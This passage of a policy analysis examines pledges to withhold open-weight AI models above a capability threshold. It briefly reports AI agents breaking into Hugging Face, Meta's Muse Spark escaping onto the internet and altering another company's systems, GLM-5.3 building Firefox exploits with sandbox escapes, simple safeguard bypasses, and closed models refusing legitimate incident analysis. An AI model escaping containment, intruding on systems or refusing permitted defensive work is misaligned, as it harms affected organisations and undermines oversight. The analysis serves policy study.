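Commey assumed these rates for illustration and notes that nobody has measured how long each group really needs. The figures of 0.39 and 0.50 also assume that the released model is equally useful to both groups. Commey's own simulations set usefulness, q, at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which narrows the difference to 0.43 against 0.47. Release would add more to adversaries than to defenders if the model were more than 28% more useful to adversaries.

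Commey also adds up each group's access over all future years, giving later years less weight. On that measure, withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey does not treat this as an argument for release, because the comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers and irreversible losses.

Opportunistic attackers can easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good when defenders have it as it does harm when sophisticated adversaries have it. Counting only these two groups, release has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 after a year. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly a full unit, so release does more harm than good if they do more than about 11% as much damage per unit as sophisticated adversaries. Any irreversible loss lowers that figure.

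Commey compared four policies at 2,048 combinations of parameters to see how much the best choice depends on the assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards came out best at 43.6% of the combinations. Giving selected defenders early access and then publishing was best at 31.3%, keeping the model closed at 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions at 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. Widening the parameter ranges raised the share for keeping the model closed to 32.3%. That policy was best at only 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range where harm from opportunistic misuse was lowest, against 38.2% in the quarter where it was highest.

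A pledge has a clearer target if it is aimed at opportunistic attackers, whom a threshold keeps out most effectively. For them, the right lower bound on the threshold is P, the best model that anyone can download. A state that can steal weights or train its own models already has access to something better than P, so the pledge delays it less.

A successful pledge would also lower these rates, since rivals' releases are one of the routes to a substitute. Suppose those releases contribute 0.5 to each group's rate. If every developer stopped publishing comparable models, the rate would fall to 0.45 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.20 for defenders. The chance of having a substitute within a year would fall from 61% to 36% for adversaries and from 50% to 18% for defenders. The pledge would delay both groups and widen the gap between them. Members could limit the effect on defenders by giving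 vetted ones access to the withheld models.

That access has to work in an emergency. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use models behind commercial APIs to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey notes that nobody knows how often such refusals happen, but one case is enough to justify testing the arrangements in advance.

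### Cyberattacks

Open models have already passed some levels that would have been natural places for a cyber threshold. In a Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into attacks that only required the victim to visit a web page. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an attacker could then read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report. Every time, the model rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw in its 27 October release.

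For this kind of attack, P has reached U, so no threshold can prevent it. Software makers can still reduce the harm by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, as Epoch AI's researchers also recommend.

Harder attacks may still be out of reach. The same method failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of spending, although a better model might succeed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed frontier models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, even though it had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a reasonable guide to what the same weights could do if someone published them.

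AISI has not reported results for open models on this network. Open models probably can't break into it unaided yet. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 is about where closed models were six to seven months earlier. A cyber threshold could therefore sit between what GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox experiment and breaking into a well-defended network unaided. If the lag holds, an open model will be able to break into such a network by about the middle of 2027, and any threshold in that range will have been crossed.

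Commey's model gives a way to judge how much a few months' delay is worth. Suppose selected defenders get the model first and need an average of 1/μ years to put protection in place. The chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Anthropic gave trusted defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. With Commey's assumed values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a four-month head start gives about a 50% chance of success and a full year gives 70%. The defenders in Anthropic's programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report. But a vulnerability stops being useful to attackers only once its users have installed a fix, so this number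 does not show how well the head start worked.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, also used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anyone can repeat the test on the published weights. If the result holds up, it weakens the case for the option that did best in Commey's simulations, because the baseline assumes that built-in safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. With safeguards this weak, a release would be closer to the minimally restricted kind.

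It is less clear whether this has already caused serious harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave of critical vulnerabilities disclosed in October, which some called "Black October", as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also thinks the heavy load on incident responders looks like a sign that the system is working. The disclosures do not show that open models were responsible, so they are weak evidence about where U is.

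### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is older and harder to interpret. In August 2025, the retrained gpt-oss-120b was still worse than experts at debugging laboratory procedures. Open models have become much more capable in general since then, so that result probably understates P.

U is uncertain too. If Anthropic's 2025 warning about Claude Opus 4 and weapons was right, a closed model was already near U, and open models a few months behind in general ability might have come close since. If the warning was overcautious, there may be plenty of room left below U. Members would have to retrain and test the strongest existing open models to learn whether a useful threshold exists.

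The nuclear case suggests that U also depends heavily on the user. According to GAO, the US Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that a fast computer's value to a weapons programme depended on how much good test data the programme had. A country starting out could build only simple weapons, for which personal computers were enough. In biology, a skilled biologist needs little from a model, while a novice would need it to replace years of laboratory practice. A pledge aimed at novices could therefore set a higher threshold than one aimed at trained people.

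The length of the delay matters less in biology than in cyber defence, because protection takes longer to arrive. Software makers can ship a fix in weeks, whereas Amodei argued that vaccines and treatments would take years. If defenders need five years on average, μ is 0.2. At Commey's adversary rate of 0.95, their chance of finishing first is at most 0.2/1.15, or 17%, however long the developer withholds the model. At an adversary rate of 0.1, the limit would be 67%. A biological threshold therefore does the most good if it prevents substitutes from appearing at all. A pledge that automatically releases every model after a year suits cyber risks much better.

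### Choosing a level when nobody knows where the danger starts

Since U is uncertain, members have to decide whether to put the threshold near P or well above it. The case for a low threshold is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a released one.

Suppose that publishing a model this year is worth 6 units and has a probability p of causing irreversible harm of 300 units. If a year of further testing would reveal the danger, waiting is better when p is above 2% (300p > 6). But if there is an 80% chance that a developer outside the pledge will publish an equivalent model during that year, waiting prevents only a fifth of the harm, and p has to be above 10%. A low threshold is therefore much easier to justify when most capable developers have joined the pledge, and it is hard to justify if nobody uses the year to run tests.

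In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. He thinks they should also be reasonably confident in the evidence, and not act on speculative estimates of catastrophe. He argues that keeping open models behind the frontier would make everybody depend on a few companies for an essential technology, which he calls "digital feudalism". Users could not inspect those companies' models or adapt them freely, and would have to trust the companies with their data.

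Brooks accepts limits on tools that have no plausible lawful use, and says governments could require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results and document their decision. But he objects to drawing a line at a given level of compute or capability, which he says creates a "regulatory cliff" near or behind the frontier. Closed developers can comply with rules above that line much more easily than open ones, because they keep control of their models.

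One part of his reading of the evidence has not held up. In August 2025 he wrote that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages", but a year later an open model could compromise a current version of Firefox for $1,000. The Firefox case still partly supports his approach, because Mozilla fixed the software and nobody had to restrict the model. That remedy is available only where defenders can act quickly. In biology, waiting for confident evidence could mean waiting for an outbreak, so the case for a low threshold is much stronger.

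The US government considered a similar choice in 2024, when the Commerce Department's NTIA compared three policies in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*: restricting weights, monitoring the models and intervening only when a danger appears, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA warned that restrictions could push talent and investment into more permissive countries, and that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. It also pointed out that people generate sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with open models far smaller than 10 billion parameters, the size at which its definition of a dual-use model begins. A pledge with a threshold near the frontier would not affect those abuses, so developers should not present it as addressing them.

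Monitoring would work only if the government could identify dangerous models before developers published them, which requires testing unreleased models. NTIA conceded that these requirements could be expensive for small companies, and a pledge needs those companies to sign.

A trailing developer would lose nothing immediately under any of these approaches. Even the lowest useful threshold is at P, so a company has to catch up with the best open model before the threshold restricts it. On the December figures, Amazon would have about 84 days of progress to make first, because Ergo was that far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raising the threshold ten points above P would give Amazon roughly another year if open models gain ten points a year. But it would also give Moonshot that room, and Amazon would have to compete with stronger open models in the meantime. A trailing company should therefore prefer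 a low threshold if it expects to stay behind, and a high one or none if it expects to lead.

Brooks's approach would suit a company that expects to lead, because the company could keep publishing until somebody produced strong evidence against a particular model. The approach would not slow the company's rivals. His sharp cutoff would also hurt a developer that reaches the threshold, because a model one point over might lose all the value of an open release. Members could soften this by making the delay proportional to the excess, such as one month per point. A cyber threshold would probably need only a few months' delay anyway.

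The domain also matters to trailing developers such as Mistral and Nvidia. A strict biological threshold would burden them little beyond the tests, since few customers want the ability it restricts. A strict cyber threshold would burden them more, because hacking skill seems to come largely with the programming skill that many customers pay for, as it did in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

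## Keeping the threshold in place as more developers reach it

Mistral and Nvidia can ignore a threshold until their models reach it, but open models have been improving quickly. A pledge that set a fixed threshold of 145 on Epoch AI's index in the summer of 2025 would have restricted DeepSeek by December and Moonshot by January 2026.

### When the free members start to pay

In the example of five developers, A, B and C began above the threshold of 85, while D and E could join without being bound because they scored 75 and 60. Suppose that every developer gains 12 points a year and the threshold stays the same.

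| Year | A | B | C | D | E | Members above 85 | Value they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 92 | 90 | 75 | 60 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 112 | 104 | 102 | 87 | 72 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 124 | 116 | 114 | 99 | 84 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 136 | 128 | 126 | 111 | 96 | 5 | 41 |

By year 3, no company is left in the free tier, and the members give up 41 a year, as much as they would have given up under a full ban at the outset. The true loss is probably higher, because the table holds the value of each company's release constant while its models improve.

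D first gives something up in year 1, when its restraint achieves least. Assume that D values the pledge at 11 a year, as the three leaders do, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of withheld capability that reaches the public. In year 1 A's best model scores 112 and the best open model scores 85, so the pledge holds back 27 points. If D leaves and publishes its model, the public gains 2 of those points. D then loses 11 × 2/27 ≈ 0.8 and gains 6.

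The leaders could threaten to quit if D does, but D would have little reason to believe them. After D's release, they would still be holding back 25 of the 27 points, which is worth 30.6 to them in total, slightly more than the 30 they give up. A year later, D's next model scores 99. If D publishes it, the leaders are holding back only 25 of 39 points, which is worth about 21 to them, so they quit and D loses the full 11.

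D's decision therefore depends on how far ahead it looks. If it leaves, it gains 5.2 in the first year and loses 5 in each later year. With the discount factor of 0.9, D gains 0.7 in total over two years but loses 3.4 over three. A startup that has to raise money within months may well leave for the first-year gain. That gain could also be larger, because with the leaders holding back, D's model, at 87, would be the strongest open model in the world. If that doubled the value of D's first release to 12, D would gain from leaving even over three years.

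A deposit of more than 5.2 would cancel the first year's gain in the basic case. Members would have to collect it while D is still in the free tier, since D has no reason to pay it later. This would add a cost to the free tier.

### A release from outside the pledge

Suppose in the pledge's first year a sixth developer, F, which never signed, publishes a model that scores 93. Members will disagree about what to do, so they need to agree on a rule in advance. A hold clause keeps the threshold at 85. A match clause lets members publish anything up to F's level. A reset clause has members choose a new threshold jointly, and in this example they take three months and settle on 93.

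| Clause | Best open model | Members it restricts | Value they give up that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 93 | A, B and C | 30 |
| Match | 93 | A | 10 |
| Reset | 93 | A, B and C for three months, then A | 15 |

Under the hold clause, B and C give up 20 without lowering public capability, because their models score 92 and 90. Only A's restraint still lowers it. F has the only open model above 85 and can take users from every member, so a hold clause rewards developers for staying outside the pledge.

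Matching removes much of that reward, since B's and C's models would compete with F's within days. It also gives D an extra free year, because D will not pass 93 until year 2. But B recovers 12 on the day F publishes, so B has a reason to hope for such a release and perhaps to help it along, such as by doing little to stop F from distilling B's paid service. A member that helped should not be allowed to match. The clause should also apply one domain at a time, since a release from F that is good at finding software flaws does not justify letting A publish a model that is dangerous in biology. Even with those limits, each match raises the threshold permanently, as with any threshold that follows the strongest open model.

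A joint decision can take such details into account, but it also gives a say to members that the restriction doesn't burden. D and E would rather keep the threshold at 85 because they would lose users to B and C if it rose. A member that never publishes weights, as Anthropic would be, could vote for 85 without giving anything up. With one vote each, these members could keep B and C under a restriction that protects nobody, and B and C would leave.

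Combining the clauses seems better than using any one alone. Members could hold for 30 days while an evaluator tests F's model, during which B and C would lose a combined 1.6 or so. They could then match F's model in the domains where it proves stronger, unless a release would cross a red line. Only a model past a red line would need a vote.

### Clauses that companies already use

Some developers' safety policies already depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if another company releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its own safeguards must also stay more protective than the other company's.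 The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The last condition prevents little if the rival has published its weights, because almost any monitored service is more protective than downloadable weights. OpenAI could restore its safeguards later if circumstances changed, but a pledge member that has matched a rival's release cannot take its weights back. A match clause therefore needs a higher standard of proof than the one OpenAI set for itself.

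That version may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power. A company that uses so much computing power on a safeguard has an obvious interest in deciding that a rival's conduct has made it pointless. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the framework on 1 September, and rated Astra as its first Critical model under it.

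Anthropic has gone further in making its promises conditional. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that approach. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not happened yet. It has also adopted additional commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are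 complying.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ when it is unclear whether rivals are complying. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released without comparable safeguards, while Anthropic's additional commitments apply only if it is confident that its rivals comply. If there are five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 59%. Anthropic would then probably not be bound, but OpenAI would be if it had confirmed no breach. A pledge on weights can fairly safely stay in force until a breach is confirmed, as OpenAI's requirements do, because anyone can see a published model. Other safeguards are much harder for a rival to observe.

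A company can also hold back without waiting for others. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic sells only closed models, so the pause doesn't indicate how a company that depends on open releases would behave.

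### How two older limits changed

The Montreal Protocol, whose exemption for low consumers resembles a free tier, also has a procedure for changing its limits. Countries can adjust the reduction schedule for any chemical already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries under Article 5 and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive notice. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.

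Countries used the procedure to tighten the limits. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the industrial countries moved their deadline to 1996. The evidence of damage had become stronger, and substitutes had made compliance cheaper. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

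The United States raised its key-length limit for encryption exports in the 1990s. From 1992, companies could sell mass-market software abroad after a quick review if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. The government then allowed 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as much work, but only for companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

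In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. The government dropped the recovery condition for 56-bit products that September, and in January 2000 it allowed retail products with keys of any length to go to most countries. Software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling stronger products. In 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated free speech, and the government loosened its rules before the courts had settled the case.

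Procedure explains only part of the difference. Compliance with the ozone treaty got cheaper each year, while the encryption limit became more costly and less useful as computers improved. A threshold for open weights will probably face the same pressure as the encryption limit, since training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Broad membership might help. The American rules did not cover foreign sellers of encryption, whereas a pledge that included most of the capable publishers would face fewer outside competitors.

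The Montreal rule of two majorities is still worth copying for planned changes. In the example, A, B and C are above the threshold, and D and E are below it. If A, B and C proposed raising it to 93, they would win a simple vote by three to two, and D and E would lose part of what they had joined for. If the change needed a separate majority in each group, D and E could block it. But when members needed to respond to F's release, the same veto would let D and E keep B and C from responding, so the matching rule should operate without a vote.

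Lowering a threshold is even harder. Trailing developers would feel safer if nobody could lower their threshold without their consent, but that guarantee would make it impossible to tighten the pledge against a reluctant member's wishes, as was done with the ozone treaty. A compromise would allow a lower threshold only for a named danger, with evidence from an evaluator and approval by the same two majorities.

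### Devices against drift

Members could give the pledge an expiry date, which would force them to reconsider an outdated threshold. But restraint is worth less to each member as a fixed date approaches. In the example, D does better by staying when three years remain, but by leaving when two remain. Even if D stayed to the end, the leaders could publish everything they had withheld on the day the pledge expired, and open capability would jump from 85 to about 136.

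A rolling term avoids most of this. Each year the members would vote on adding another year, so three years would remain as long as they kept renewing. If they voted against it, everybody would have three years' warning. The vote would also be a good time to retest the best open models. OpenAI treats any single test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because tools and methods improve. A published model can therefore turn out stronger than it seemed, and a threshold that looked safe when the members agreed on it may no longer be safe.

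Independent measurement stops members from moving the threshold through generous scoring, but the evaluator must be able to finish its evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American framework centred on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the institute concluded that the test would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

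Under a pledge, the same problem would grow as more developers passed the threshold. Suppose each member above the threshold submits four models a year and the evaluator can test 12. That is enough for A, B and C. When D passes the threshold, four models a year go untested, and when E does, eight. If members may publish when the evaluator misses its deadline, the pledge becomes weaker just as more members come under it. Members should have to wait by default, but then they need some protection against a slow evaluator. They could be allowed to use a second approved laboratory after, say, 60 days, paid for from a common fund.

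With a fixed delay, members no longer hold back an ever larger stock of models. For example, a pledge could let developers release each model's weights a year after they first sell access to it, and let any member release a model sooner if it only matches the best open model.

| Year | Members a fixed threshold of 85 restricts | Gap between A's best model and the best open one | Members a one-year delay restricts | Gap between A's best model and the best open one |
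|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 27 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 51 | 3 | 12 |

In year 1, A publishes the model that scored 100 a year earlier. D's 87 is now well below the best open model, so D may publish it at once. D's later models and E's models also stay behind A's year-old releases, so neither developer has to hold anything back. The gap stops growing too, which leaves less to gain by defecting. Of all the devices, a delay does the most to keep developers in the free tier free to publish.

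The delay protects the public for only a year, however. If models become dangerous at 110, A passes that level in year 1 and anyone can download such a model in year 2. A short delay suits cyber risks much better than biological ones, so members could use a delay for general capability and keep a fixed threshold for the few abilities that take years to defend against.

A release can also depend on evidence instead of a fixed date. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab has proposed starting with a monitored service and widening access in stages, up to a full release, as the evidence supports it. This handles unexpected findings better, but a trailing developer cannot plan around it, and whoever judges the evidence could delay a competitor's model indefinitely.

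Warning periods would give members time to prepare for a newcomer's costs. A developer within 12 points of the threshold would have to tell the others, giving them about a year's notice in the example. D would have to declare at once and E about 13 months later. The leaders could use the year to arrange a payment or a licensing deal before D has a model it wants to publish.

D might not want to tell its rivals how close it is to the threshold, so it should report to the evaluator, which could announce only that a member is near. Sudden jumps in capability are harder to handle. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3, which was only 14 weeks older, and a warning based on K3's score would have missed that jump. So members should also have to give notice when they begin a large training run or a long programme of reinforcement learning.

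### Pressure on developers that stay outside

F may not join even if it is offered payments and the pledge is well drafted. Governments can make staying outside more expensive in several ways, each affecting a different part of F's business.

Export controls are the most familiar tool. They cannot stop the spread of weights that are already public, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work at the right chokepoints. These are stages that a few suppliers control, such as the manufacture of advanced chips.

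The US briefly controlled access to finished models in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the control nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal to comparable models being available elsewhere. The extra safeguards may also explain it, so the episode is weak evidence about controls in general. The order applied to a company that never publishes weights, and it would not have restricted F.

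Chip controls could slow F down before it has a model to publish. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that well-designed controls on chips, memory and networking equipment raise Chinese developers' costs and lengthen their timelines. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that developers have adapted with more efficient methods and that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open models. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws on CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War committee for coordinating export controls, also asks whether controls on China can be as effective as their advocates claim.

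Delaying other developers may be enough for a pledge. According to an essay in Just Security, controls are unlikely to determine who leads in AI, because open releases spread innovation so widely, but they can cause delay. If F scores 81 today and chip controls cut its yearly gain from 12 points to 6, it reaches 93 in two years instead of one, which gives the members a second year in which their restraint works.

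The controls may also make F more eager to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese startups with few chips struggle to both serve users and train their next model. An open release lets other companies supply the computing power to serve users. Chip controls therefore slow a company like Moonshot but make its open releases more valuable to it. Easing the controls for companies that join the pledge might work better than tightening them for everyone, though no government has offered this.

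Restricting market access is another way to apply pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist. A pledge could supply such a standard. Z.ai says it publishes weights because American customers will not buy its API, and it would lose much of that reason if American cloud companies declined to host open models above the threshold. Criminals could still download the model from elsewhere, so the measure would work only by reducing F's revenue.

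A government that restricted the weights themselves might also face a constitutional challenge, as the US government did over encryption. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

American companies face a legal risk of their own if they join. Competitors who agree not to release a product may be restricting output, which competition law generally treats harshly, and paying B to hold back could look worse. Even sharing security information makes companies nervous. According to an essay on antitrust uncertainty in Just Security, in-house lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies because the law is too unclear. The legal risk may deter small startups most, since they have the least to spend on lawyers,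 and they are the companies a free tier is supposed to attract.

A safe harbour, meaning legal protection from such claims, would remove that obstacle. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose one for laboratories that cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

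The trade would fit a tiered pledge if the scheduled releases stayed below the threshold. Users would have a steady supply of American models, so fewer of them would need F's. But the proposal is meant to win users back from Chinese developers, which creates pressure to publish stronger models whenever they do. The safe harbour is also worth more to American companies than to Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it could help keep A, B and C in the pledge if they are American, but it gives a Chinese F little reason to sign.

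Webster has no doubt that China's government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, and infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He does not read Xi Jinping's July speech as a blanket endorsement of openness, because Xi encouraged it but also called for security and controllability. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a ban, because the state already monitors domestic platforms closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

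Chinese officials have discussed limits with leading developers, and on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models, but not access through websites or APIs. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue, but even simplified licensing would let officials hold one back. If they used that power above an agreed threshold, it would bind every Chinese publisher at once, which no private pledge could do. Foreign members would then depend on Beijing to keep the threshold where it was.

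Many supporters of open models expect government thresholds to treat those models unfairly. In July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that any capability threshold for government review would rise far more slowly for open models than for closed ones. He argued that closed models are easier to secure and that the companies selling them lobby more effectively. He also expected Washington to ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open models. The White House instead exempted open models from its August framework, so that forecast has not come true so far, and his prediction about thresholds remains untested.

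*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, discusses a security test in which Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that this was no reason to test it less. That argument supports testing open and closed models equally, which doesn't necessarily mean applying the same threshold to both.

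Lambert's worry applies to a pledge too, because the speed of the threshold determines how long the free tier lasts. A developer with score x that gains g points a year reaches a threshold θ that rises by s points a year after

t = (θ − x) / (g − s)

years. D, at 75 and gaining 12 points a year, reaches a fixed threshold of 85 in ten months. If the threshold rises by 4 points a year, D has 15 months. If it rises by 12, D never reaches it. Members could write the rate into the text, for example by setting the threshold at the level closed models had reached a year earlier. Trailing developers would then know how fast it would rise, and nobody would have to lobby for each increase. Lambert himself thinks that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world is not close to one.
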